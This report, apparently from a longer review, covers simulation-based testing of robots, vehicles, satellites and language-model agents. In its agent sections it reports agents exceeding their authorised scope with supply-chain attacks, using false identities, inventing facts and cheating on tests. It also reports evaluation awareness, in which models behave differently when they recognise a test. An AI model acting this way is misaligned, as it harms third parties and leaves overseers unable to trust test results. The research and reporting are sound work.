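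SureSim obtains a confidence interval that is valid for small samples by testing every candidate value for the average real score with imaginary bets. Two gamblers start with half a unit each. One bets that the data will lie above the candidate value, and the other that they will lie below it. If the candidate is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that either gambler ever reaches 10 units is at most one in ten. SureSim rejects every candidate for which either gambler reaches 10 units, and the remaining values form a 90 per cent interval. The guarantee requires random sampling and scores within known limits. Unlike the worst-case bounds, it does not require a limit on the simulator's error in each state.

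### What SureSim saved

The researchers tested two policies on a robot arm, using about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and took more simulated objects from an existing collection. Scores ran from 0 for no grasp to 1 for a completed task, with partial credit in between.

The first policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate and was tested on other objects. For each object, the team averaged five real trials and 100 simulated ones. With 60 objects in the paired set, the correlation between real and simulated scores was about 0.7. Adding 700 simulated objects reduced the width of the 90 per cent interval from 0.187 to 0.16. This required over 25 per cent fewer real tests than reaching the same precision through real tests alone.

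The second policy, a general-purpose one fine-tuned on seven objects, had to put objects in a box from four starting positions. The average score was 0.825 in real runs and 0.820 in simulation, but the run-by-run correlation was only 0.59. The saving was just over 20 per cent.

When the researchers left out the hardest starting position, the policy's real score rose to 0.983 and the correlation fell to −0.05. SureSim then saved nothing, because the real scores hardly varied and their differences from the simulated scores varied about twice as much. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) has since adopted the same kind of correction for tests of delicate manipulation.

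### How much correlation is worth

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method, control variates, which multiplies the simulated scores by a weight before applying the correction. A less informative simulator gets a smaller weight. With the best weight, the width of the interval is multiplied by √(1 − ρ²k/(k + n)), where n is the number of pairs, k is the number of further simulated runs and ρ is the run-by-run correlation. With unlimited simulated runs, the factor becomes √(1 − ρ²).

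Suppose a robot succeeds in 60 per cent of 50 real trials. By the usual large-sample formula, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends 13.6 percentage points on either side of that figure (1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/50)). The table shows the best that unlimited simulation can do.

| Run-by-run correlation | Half-width of the interval | Real trials needed for the same width without simulation |
|---|---|---|
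| 0 | 13.6 points | 50 |
| 0.3 | 13.0 points | 55 |
| 0.6 | 10.9 points | 78 |
| 0.8 | 8.1 points | 139 |
| 0.95 | 4.2 points | 513 |

If simulated and real scores have a correlation of 0.3, a million simulated runs improve the estimate of the real score about as much as five more real runs would. At a correlation of 0.8, 200 simulated runs reduce the half-width of the confidence interval to 9.5 points, but adding more simulated runs can't reduce it below 8.1.

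SureSim always uses a weight of one. If real and simulated scores vary equally, this gives a large-sample half-width of 8.6 points at a correlation of 0.8, but 16.1 points at 0.3, which is wider than if the simulator were ignored. With equal variation, a weight of one reduces the half-width only if the correlation is above 0.5.

Luo and colleagues tested their method on real driving under one policy, with 138 paired episodes at intersections and 75 on curved roads. At intersections, simulation reduced the variance of the estimate for closest distance to another vehicle by 82.9 per cent. Matching that with real driving alone would take 807 episodes. The correlations between simulated and real scores were above 0.9, probably in part because the simulator had reconstructed recorded drives. In a test of a four-legged robot's speed control, the correlation was only 0.07 and the variance fell by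 less than 1 per cent. Training a small model to predict real scores from simulated ones raised the correlation to 0.62, but this used 50 of the 200 pairs, so the variance fell by only about 6 per cent.

Badithela and colleagues argue that control-variate intervals can be too narrow when there are few pairs, because the tester estimates both the weight and the variance from those same pairs. In their tests on artificial data with a known average, some of the intervals missed the true value more often than their stated confidence level allows, especially as the amount of simulated data grew. SureSim's intervals contained the true value at least as often as their stated level requires. The half-widths in the table therefore describe an ideal case where the tester already knows the correlation.

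### Which real trials to run

The correction applies only to the kind of situation covered by the real trials. If all 50 took place in dry weather, the tester can't use them to estimate the simulator's errors in rain. Luo and colleagues note that developers often collect data mainly from interesting or dangerous situations, which violates the method's assumption unless the tester reweights the results.

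The simulated runs have to come from the same distribution too. Badithela and colleagues had no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models, so their extra simulated objects came from a different source than the paired ones. In the test with four starting positions, the simulated average was 0.820 for the paired objects and 0.772 for the extra ones. With these averages, the formula gives an estimate of about 0.78, but the real average was 0.825. The extra objects may have been harder. The correction can't remove this difference, because it compares real and simulated scores only for the paired objects.

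### Why rare accidents defeat the method

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian in one of every 10,000 crossings. The chance that 50 real trials include a collision is about 1 in 200. If neither the real trials nor the paired simulated runs contain a collision, every difference between them is zero. The large-sample formula then gives a correction of zero with no uncertainty, so the tester's estimate is just the simulator's own collision rate.

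If 50 pairs show no disagreement, the two settings could still disagree in nearly 6 per cent of crossings. The real collision rate could therefore be hundreds of times higher than 1 in 10,000. Ruling out missed failures at a rate of even 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 pairs with no missed failures.

A good simulator reduces the number of real trials needed but still leaves far too many. To estimate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 to within half its value, a tester needs about 154,000 real trials without simulation. With unlimited simulated runs and a correlation of 0.8 between simulated and real results, the tester still needs about 55,000. A correlation that high is hard to achieve for rare events. If failures are equally rare in both settings, the correlation is roughly the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces in the same runs, so the simulator would have to reproduce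 about four in five.

Luo and colleagues say that their method estimates averages and may not capture safety-critical risks. Testers could use importance sampling, running more of their real trials in situations that look dangerous in simulation. This helps only with dangers that the simulator can reveal. If the simulator leaves out the cause of an accident, such as mud on a sensor, testers have no reason to run more trials with muddy sensors, and the accident stays as rare in the real trials as on the road.

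## Language-model agents tested in simulated settings

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, chooses actions such as sending an e-mail, searching the web or running a command. Its simulator needs stand-ins for the agent's tools, the people it deals with, the money it spends and the effects of its actions. The simulator does not need physics or camera images, because nearly all the agent's input is text.

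### Tools that another model makes up

ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early simulator of this kind. When the agent calls a tool, for example to transfer money, a second language model reads the tool's description and the record of the run so far, then writes a reply that the tool might have sent. Because the real tool never runs, a tester can try an agent with a tool that nobody has built yet. Another language model serves as the test oracle. It reads the finished run and judges whether the agent did anything risky.

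In ToolEmu, the language model that simulates the tools can cause a spurious failure by inventing a reply that no real bank would send. The model that evaluates the agent can cause one by mistaking a harmless action for a dangerous one. ToolEmu's developers had people check whether reported failures could really occur. This kind of review identifies spurious failures, but it can't find a danger that the simulated tools never produced.

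Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, used a similar design for longer runs at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They found that the simulating model made mistakes when a reply had to be exactly right. One example is a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. A language model can easily write a plausible but wrong hash, but the same file always gives the same hash, so an agent that checks it will find the mismatch. They therefore gave the simulating model small tools for handling such values.

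### A simulated business and a real one

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulates a vending-machine business to test whether an agent can keep doing an easy job for months. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It uses a real search engine to find products, orders them from wholesalers by e-mail, and instructs a second agent that stocks the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. If a wholesaler is a real company, the language model GPT-4o writes its reply using information about the company from the web.

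The simulator uses a formula in place of customers. For each product, GPT-4o sets a reference price, a normal level of daily sales and a price elasticity, which determines how sharply sales fall as the price rises. Suppose people buy 8 cans of a drink a day at $2, and each 1 per cent increase in price cuts sales by 1.5 per cent. If the price rises by 25 per cent to $2.50, sales fall by 37.5 per cent to 5 cans. The simulator also adjusts sales for the weekday, the month, the weather and the range of products, and adds random noise.

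Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst result was $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing. In its best run, it kept track of stock and daily sales, and correctly noted that sales rose at weekends. In its shortest run, it treated orders as delivered before they had arrived, so it had nothing to put in the machine. It then announced that the business was closing and, when the $2 fee continued, tried to contact the FBI.

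Every model had some runs that went wrong in similar ways. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and when the agent's memory filled up. Their simulator was detailed enough to expose the delivery mistake because that mistake, like the ArduPilot bug that four commands could trigger, depends only on the order of events.

Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, then worked with Anthropic on a real shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Employees bought real goods and could message the agent, nicknamed Claudius, on Slack. The set-up was still partly artificial, because the agent's e-mail tool couldn't send real e-mails and Andon Labs played the wholesalers without telling the agent.

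The shop lost money. Some of its problems resembled those in the simulation, but others had no counterpart there.

| Problem | Vending-Bench | Project Vend, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on false information | Treated orders as delivered too early | Told customers to pay into an account that it had made up |
| Confusion that escalates | Tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee | Claimed to be a person in a blue blazer and tried to e-mail Anthropic's security staff |
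| Poor business decisions | Ordered new products instead of using those in storage | Sold metal cubes for less than they cost |
| Giving in to customers | Customers could not ask for anything | Handed out discount codes and free items |
| Ignoring a generous offer | Customers could not make offers | Did not take up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15 |

Vending-Bench couldn't reveal the last two problems because its customers can only buy or not buy, and can't send messages. The formula also leaves out what else is available nearby. Claudius kept charging $3 for Coke Zero next to a refrigerator where employees could get it for free, even after a customer pointed this out. A designer could have another language model play customers who haggle, but only after thinking of haggling. Nobody planned the run of orders for tungsten cubes, which began when an employee asked for one as a joke.

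Comparing these two cases is not a controlled experiment, because the models, tools and products differed. Anthropic's employees were also unusual customers who started trying to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could talk to it, so some of the real shop's problems might not occur in an ordinary office.

The blue-blazer episode is also hard to interpret. It began when Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and it lasted until the next day, April Fool's Day. Anthropic doesn't know what caused it, but notes that the set-up was somewhat deceptive. For instance, the agent had been told it was using e-mail when its messages were going through Slack. The failure may therefore have been caused by the few artificial parts of an otherwise real shop.

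### What changed in later rounds

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that newer Claude models ran the shop, which expanded to New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, look up prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Its instructions also required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Money-losing weeks became rare.

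Anthropic considers the required checks one of the most effective changes. But it introduced the new models, tools and instructions over the same period, so the sales figures can't show how much each change contributed. The agent's job also became easier because its customers, who were employees, grew tired of pressing for discounts. A simulator with fixed customers would have kept that pressure constant and allowed a fairer comparison of the old and new agents.

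Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, so a tester who counted only discounts would have recorded a success, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

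Customers still found ways to exploit the agents. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Claudius then announced that an employee had become the real chief executive. Anthropic concludes that simulations such as Vending-Bench "only get you so far" and cites the variety of unexpected situations as a reason for running a real shop.

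Business simulations have become longer and more varied. *AutoVend* (2026) lists tests that cover online stores and a supermarket, as well as Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year and has a version with several competing agents. A longer run gives record-keeping mistakes more time to build up, but testers still can't learn whether an agent can resist a persuasive customer unless the simulation includes one.

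### Agents that recognise a test

Roboticists warned in the 1990s that simulation can change the problem. A simulated road with too much grip, for example, changes a driving planner's results. A language-model agent can also take an odd detail as a sign that it is in a test and choose its actions accordingly.

The resulting error can be a missed failure or a spurious one. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A model may also deliberately underperform, or cheat by using the fact that its task is a test.

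The clues can be hard to remove. In April 2026, AISI described an agent it had placed in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Despite the researchers' initial countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of the human operators and a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Li and colleagues showed models 746 records of conversations and agent runs, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, to measure how well the models could recognise tests. A model answered up to five yes/no questions about each record, and the record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers summarised the scores with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

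The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest scored highest. Li and colleagues build on a study by Needham and colleagues (2025), which found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent runs.

These numbers depend partly on the questions asked and on which model the real conversations come from. Questions that work well for one model can work badly for another, so Li and colleagues chose a separate set for each. Every model judged real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 to be the least test-like, so a researcher who draws the real conversations from several models without correcting for this can rank the tested models in the wrong order.

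The mix of formats may also make recognition look easier than it is. Chat conversations made up 76 per cent of the test records but only 56 per cent of the real ones. A model that called every chat a test and every other record real would get an AUROC of about 0.60. The measured scores are far higher, but because of this difference in formats, they don't directly measure how often an agent would recognise one carefully built simulation.

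A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider on its own whether it is in one. To find out whether it does, researchers read the reasoning that some models write before they act. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs in one set of tests. Anthropic reported that the share of runs with such reasoning rose from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are lower bounds, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

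Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can look for signs that it recognizes a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six models, the numbers that pass between their layers. At the best layer of each model, the classifier separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the activations contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but not that the models use it when they choose what to do.

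### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Evidence is mixed on whether language models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to do so. By adjusting the model's activations, they could make it behave during a test as it did with real users. Because they had trained the difference into the model, the experiment shows that the method can work, but not that ordinary models behave this way. Li and colleagues cite several other studies in which altering activations linked to test recognition changed how models behaved on safety tests.

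The same 2026 paper also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. The two sets of findings can both be right. If a model often recognises tests without saying so, the runs without such a statement also include recognised tests, and comparing the two groups will understate the effect. According to the same paper, Nayan and colleagues (2026) found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently. A tester therefore can't assume that the model with the highest recognition score changes its behaviour most.

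Agents that recognise tests can also distort comparisons between versions. Suppose two versions of an agent each misbehave in 10 per cent of real tasks, and neither misbehaves when it recognises a test. If the old version recognises 20 per cent of the simulated tasks and the new one recognises 60 per cent, the old version will misbehave in 8 per cent of the simulated tasks and the new one in 4 per cent. The new version will look twice as safe, even though both misbehave equally often in real tasks.

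OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation that used more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of its coding agent, Codex. Drawing the tasks from real work makes the simulation more realistic, and the improvement may well be genuine. But OpenAI says that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can establish, and the flag counts alone can't show whether the newer model behaves better or is just better at recognising tests.

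*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

### Simulated attacks and live ones

AISI has tested agents both in full simulation and with access to the live internet. For the simulated tests, Souly and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios, most of which placed an agent partway through a difficult cybersecurity exercise. The agent received a summary of earlier failed attempts, and the internet appeared to be available by accident. The instructions listed the systems it was allowed to attack. Another language model, usually Claude Opus 5, wrote all the replies from tools, websites and people. The researchers switched off the filters that normally block this kind of cybersecurity activity.

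The researchers recorded how often the agent went beyond the listed systems. At the most severe stage, it tried to plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra did this in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out the behaviour, so these rates can't be read as rates for ordinary use. The ranking is more reliable, though not perfectly fair to GPT-6 Astra, because ten of the 100 scenarios were those that had most often led it to misbehave in early tests. Even if it had reached the most severe stage in every run of those ten, it would still have done so in about 21 per cent of the other runs, assuming the overall rate covers all 100 scenarios equally. GPT-5.5 was tested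 on fewer scenarios, so its rate of zero is less certain.

One of the stand-ins, an automatic reply used in place of a human operator, probably affected the results. In the ten selected scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 per cent of runs. The reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement, and it treated this as permission in 44 per cent of runs. A human operator might have refused. However, people also leave real agents running unattended, so the failure could occur outside a test.

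The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often agents took unsanctioned actions. When the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope, runs with such actions in a subset of scenarios fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. Developers can act on this finding even without knowing the true failure rate.

Souly and colleagues also tried to make the simulation more convincing. If the agent noticed an error in a reply, the simulating model could rewrite the reply or return to an earlier point in the run. GPT-6 Astra still found some genuine errors, including a fault in a simulated human-verification test, and claimed to find others that weren't there. Elsewhere it wrote that a simulated software maintainer was a real person, or that it should treat the effects of its actions as real. The researchers think that awareness of the simulation may have caused some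 of the misbehaviour, and they call this the main potential limitation of their results. To measure how much the repairs changed the agent's behaviour, the researchers would have to run the same scenarios with and without the repairs.

The live runs took place earlier, in July 2026, and AISI did not intend them to test this behaviour. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that researchers were comparing two cyber ranges, closed networks of computers built to resemble those of real organisations. They ran seven models 122 times in total, with the filters off and internet access enabled. OpenAI says the internet access was meant to let the agents download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's, and that they were authorised to attack only the simulated networks.

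In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

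GPT-5.6 Sol's 6.3 per cent in simulation is not directly comparable with its 1 run in 35, or about 3 per cent, on the live internet. The simulated agents began after a series of failures, while the live agents worked through a cyber range, sometimes with faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible within its limits. The simulated figure includes only the most severe stage, while the live figure includes any unsanctioned action. Even if the runs were independent, 1 in 35 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 0.1 to about 15 per cent.

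The live runs weren't fully independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind. Such influence between runs could not appear in a simulation that starts afresh each time.

If researchers ran the same tasks in both settings, they could in principle use a few paired runs to correct the simulated rate, as SureSim does for robots. With language-model agents, the real run in each pair could harm people who never agreed to take part, so this method is largely ruled out. The live runs do show that agents can take actions of this kind outside a simulation. Souly and colleagues built their scenarios partly from such incidents.

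AISI doesn't yet know how far the live agents' reasoning treated the situation as a fictional exercise. The same uncertainty arose in four incidents that Anthropic describes. Its models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. An agent that misbehaves only when it believes it is in a simulation can still do real damage if it is wrong, so a failure that depends on this belief is not always spurious.

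### Tests of ability

An agent's ability to recognize a test matters less when testers only want to know whether it can do something at all. The agent might hide an ability, but it can't complete a break-in beyond its abilities unless it cheats. Testers do need to check for cheating, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found some in all of its cyber capability tests.

AISI's Zero Energy range tests agents in a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The agents had no internet access during the runs.

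Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the range had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff watching for intruders, and that one of Windows' standard defences was switched off because it didn't work well with the simulation's technology. Those omissions made the attack easier. It also reports that the range had no real users and none of the outdated software that accumulates in most organisations, and a real intruder might have found weaknesses in both. Because some omissions could raise the success rate and others could lower it, the rate in the range is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate against a real company.

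A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking through the outer ones. The runs therefore show what the models could do from inside the network, but not whether they could have got there from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

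## What developers report and what safety assessors require

Researchers can spend months comparing a simulator with the real world, but developers usually have much less information when they choose one. The authorities that approve vehicles then have to decide whether to accept the simulation results as evidence.

### A survey of robotics developers

In *Simulation for Robotics Test Automation* (2021), Afzal, Katz and colleagues report on an online survey from November 2019. They recruited developers through robotics forums, social media and mailing lists. The results cover only the 82 of 151 participants who completed the survey. More than two-thirds of those 82 had worked with robot software for over three years. About 79 per cent had worked in academia at some point and 66 per cent in industry.

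The researchers labelled each written answer with one or more short codes. After settling disagreements about the codes, they sorted the codes into categories and looked for themes that connected the categories. For example, the complaint that "setting up a simulation environment is too much work" became part of a theme about building test scenarios. The researchers identified ten challenges.

| What the challenge affects | Challenges |
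|---|---|
| Any use of simulation | The reality gap; complexity; missing capabilities |
| Testing | Results that can't be reproduced; the work of building scenarios; computing costs |
| Automated testing | Missing automation features; difficulty running on shared test servers; crashes and timing errors; unstable programming interfaces |

Of the 82 respondents, 69 had used simulation for testing. Of those, 42 had tried to automate it, and 33 of the 42 ran into difficulties. Some of these difficulties would remain even with more realistic physics. One respondent had to connect a physical display to a server before the simulator would run properly, and another needed a program that imitated mouse clicks.

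Twenty-eight respondents had decided against simulation for at least one project. Fifteen of them cited lack of realism or accuracy, and the same number cited lack of time or resources. Six lacked the expertise, and four had no simulator for their robot.

The survey doesn't allow an equally direct comparison with poor reproducibility or missing automation. Neither was among the listed reasons for avoiding simulation, and Afzal and colleagues don't rank the ten challenges by how many people raised them. But when asked which features were most useful for testing, respondents chose custom plug-ins, programming interfaces and recording tools more often than advanced graphics or high-performance physics.

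### What developers can know about their simulators

Developers can reliably report that a simulator crashed or that their company gave them no time to automate tests. They judge less reliably whether a simulator is too unrealistic to be useful, because someone who abandons it never learns which faults it would have revealed. Naïo's engineers had similar doubts about their simulator before tests in randomly generated fields revealed the weeding robot's most important fault. But some complaints are specific enough to check. One respondent's model left out the tyres, so it behaved unrealistically in fast corners, as the bicycle model also does.

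The percentages may not hold for robotics developers in general, because all 82 respondents had used a simulator. The survey counted informal manual checks as testing, so the 84 per cent who had tested in simulation may not have done so systematically. The answers describe 2019 tools, and Afzal and colleagues note that newer simulators had already begun to address some of the problems, for instance by running many simulations in parallel.

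One respondent wanted a simulator whose physics could be kept simple for proving a concept and made more detailed for validation. To use it well, a developer would have to know how much detail each test needs.

### Enough detail for the test

Under the University of York's guidance, whether a simulation is adequate depends on its use, so a test of sensing can omit a detailed model of the vehicle's motion. A test of decisions may still need realistic sensing. Tests that gave the Donkey Car's planner exact obstacle positions did not reveal the late detections that made the complete car fail.

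In *2.7 Using simulation*, practical advice that accompanies the guidance, Ryan, Fetcher and Imai say that developers need grounds for trusting the quality of the simulator's software, the match between its sensor data and real data, and both its pass and fail results. Their example is a self-driving golf cart that used cameras, a laser scanner and a neural network to decide when to speed up, slow down or stop.

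In one set of tests, the real cart drove on rollers in a room, and the testers placed a panel representing a person or a car in front of it. The room was too short for normal driving distances, so they reduced the distances at which the cart would slow down or stop. The cart's vision sensors had been fairly accurate at the original distances, but their readings varied widely at the shorter ones. The artificial layout therefore made the behaviour of even real sensors unrepresentative.

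The team also tested the software in a fully virtual environment, where the main problem was timing. The simulated laser scanner ran too slowly, so they used only the front 30 degrees of its view and showed that this did not affect the cases they were testing. Even so, the system needed about a minute to process 57 seconds of data, and the delay accumulated. If the unprocessed images queued up, a cart travelling at 5 metres per second would, after a minute, be reacting to images taken 15 metres back.

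The timing also varied between runs, so the tests were not repeatable. If a developer changes the software and gets a different result, the cause could be the change or the simulator. Ryan and colleagues still thought a good simulator could sometimes be better than an expensive physical test.

### Choosing a test bench for each case

Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021), in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, propose choosing a test bench and its configuration separately for each test case. A test bench is the hardware and software that runs a test, from a desktop program to a real car. A configuration is the combination of parts and settings used. Two tests on the same bench can differ in what they show if their configurations differ. For example, one bench may offer both a single-track model of the car's motion, such as the bicycle model, and a slower double-track model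 that represents the left and right wheels separately.

They use the term "sufficiently valid" because a simulation model is valid only for a particular purpose. They also say that a model should be no more detailed than that purpose requires, because extra detail makes it less efficient. Efficiency matters because the number of test cases can be enormous. They cite a calculation by Amersbach that one set of scenarios contains 10³¹ possible test cases, which his method would reduce to 120 million, but warn that such figures depend on many assumptions. If each of the 120 million cases took ten seconds to simulate, 1,000 computers could run them all in two weeks. The GoMentum track tests completed about 25 runs in half a day, and at that pace the same cases would take more than 6,000 years.

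In the braking scenario, suppose a team wants to know whether a car travelling at 15 metres per second will stop for a pedestrian standing 25 metres ahead. The answer depends on detection delay and braking, but not on steering, so a single-track model is detailed enough for the car's motion. The configuration that takes the least effort combines this model with the cautious ranges used earlier, a delay of 0 to 0.6 seconds and braking of 6 to 8 metres per second squared. With these ranges, the car may need up to 27.8 metres to stop, so the team cannot tell whether it will stop in time.

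The team next runs the detection software on the car's own processor, using recorded sensor data, and finds that the delay is always between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. The longest stopping distance falls to 24.75 metres, which leaves a margin of only 25 centimetres. Small errors in the model could easily exceed that. The team then measures the brakes and finds that they always achieve a deceleration of at least 7 metres per second squared. This reduces the longest stopping distance to 22.1 metres, so the team can accept the pass. The case required two measurements on real equipment, but the simplest motion model was good enough.

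This procedure depends on knowing when a configuration is valid. Steimle and colleagues say that experts usually choose the configuration themselves and then check it by comparing graphs of simulated and measured data by eye. This usually doesn't provide objective evidence that the simulation was good enough for a safety decision. Their own method is meant to make the choice systematic, but it still needs expert judgement for some of its inputs. SimFusion's classifier makes a similar choice automatically, but it learned only to predict when an abstract simulator agrees with a detailed one.

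### Abstract simulation as an entry gate

Developers can also test a whole system in increasingly realistic stages, starting with an abstract simulator. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) did this with a neural network that controls where a small satellite points. The network had to keep a sensor aimed in a chosen direction while keeping the Sun at least 45 degrees from the sensor's line of sight.

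The team first ran thousands of tests using textbook equations of motion, including automated searches for failures. At this stage of their framework, a controller must meet basic requirements, but need not be perfect, before developers spend money on more realistic tests. The team then used a more detailed simulation of the satellite. After that, they ran ten tests with the software on the flight processor and eight that added a duplicate of the satellite's attitude control board. All of these tests were closed-loop.

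The tests on the flight processor revealed that the controller was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres, and that the software was calculating pointing commands incorrectly. The team had not fixed either problem after the earlier simulations. At an entry gate, such misses are less serious because later stages may catch them. Spurious failures can do more harm there, because they may lead developers to redesign a controller that works.

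The later stages include too few tests to catch rare faults reliably. If a fault appears in one run in 100, and only when the flight processor is involved, all 18 of these tests have an 83 per cent chance of missing it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend safeguards during flight as well. One is a monitor, trained on simulated data, that predicts when the controller will stop meeting its requirements. On data from the flight, its predictions began to worsen about 350 seconds before the satellite, to avoid the Sun, turned too far from its target to meet the pointing requirement.

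In orbit, the satellite kept the Sun out of the forbidden zone. Its simulated and real orientations differed by less than 5 degrees for most of the test, with the largest differences after big turns. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that tests on the ground can accurately predict behaviour in orbit. However, they ran the simulations for this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions, which nobody could have known precisely in advance. They say that tests before a flight are mainly useful for showing trends and the likely range of performance.

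The satellite was also unusually well suited to abstract simulation because its motion in orbit closely follows the textbook equations, and the tests involved no perception software or other actors. A car among pedestrians is much harder to represent this simply.

### What vehicle rules require

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lets a manufacturer use simulation to support the approval of a fully automated vehicle if the manufacturer shows that the simulation is credible. Assessors consider what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces the target data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and its operating conditions.

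Much of the required evidence concerns how the manufacturer builds and manages the simulator. The manufacturer must keep every version that produced data for certification and be able to trace each result to its version. It must also document how it validated the models and how much error it would accept. The approval authority examines these documents, including evidence that the people who validate and use the simulator have the necessary experience.

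The assessment defines an "envelope" within which the manufacturer can use the simulator as evidence. Suppose a manufacturer has shown that a bicycle model closely matches its car up to a sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared. The manufacturer could then use the model for bends with a radius of at least 33 metres at 10 metres per second, or at least 208 metres at 25 metres per second. Tests in tighter bends would need a better model or a real car.

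These principles therefore require evidence that a simulator is valid for a given purpose, rather than one level of fidelity for every simulator. An abstract simulator could qualify for a narrow use, and a detailed one could be rejected if the manufacturer hadn't validated it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for automated valet parking but left the credibility principles unchanged. According to EUR-Lex, the UN regulation on driver-assistance systems has its own annex on the credibility of simulation.

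The UN's vehicle-regulation forum also adopted global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The new regulation is number 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It was not yet in force in early October. François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles, expected it to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*.

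UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must ensure their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. The proposal for a parallel Global Technical Regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), calls for track and real-world tests as well as virtual ones. It also requires a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle can drive safely.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes an earlier draft that required a vehicle to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. To show this by comparing simulated accident rates, a manufacturer would need realistic scenario frequencies as well as credible physics.

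Officials are still working out how to apply the rules. A draft guidance document, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), covers ways to assess the credibility of simulations but adds no new obligations. It was due for further review in September 2026. At a separate workshop in May, participants discussed extending virtual testing to other UN vehicle rules. Most wanted to build on the text for automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026), but they still had to agree on safety margins, credibility levels and the skills auditors need. Without that agreement, two authorities could reach different decisions about the same simulator.
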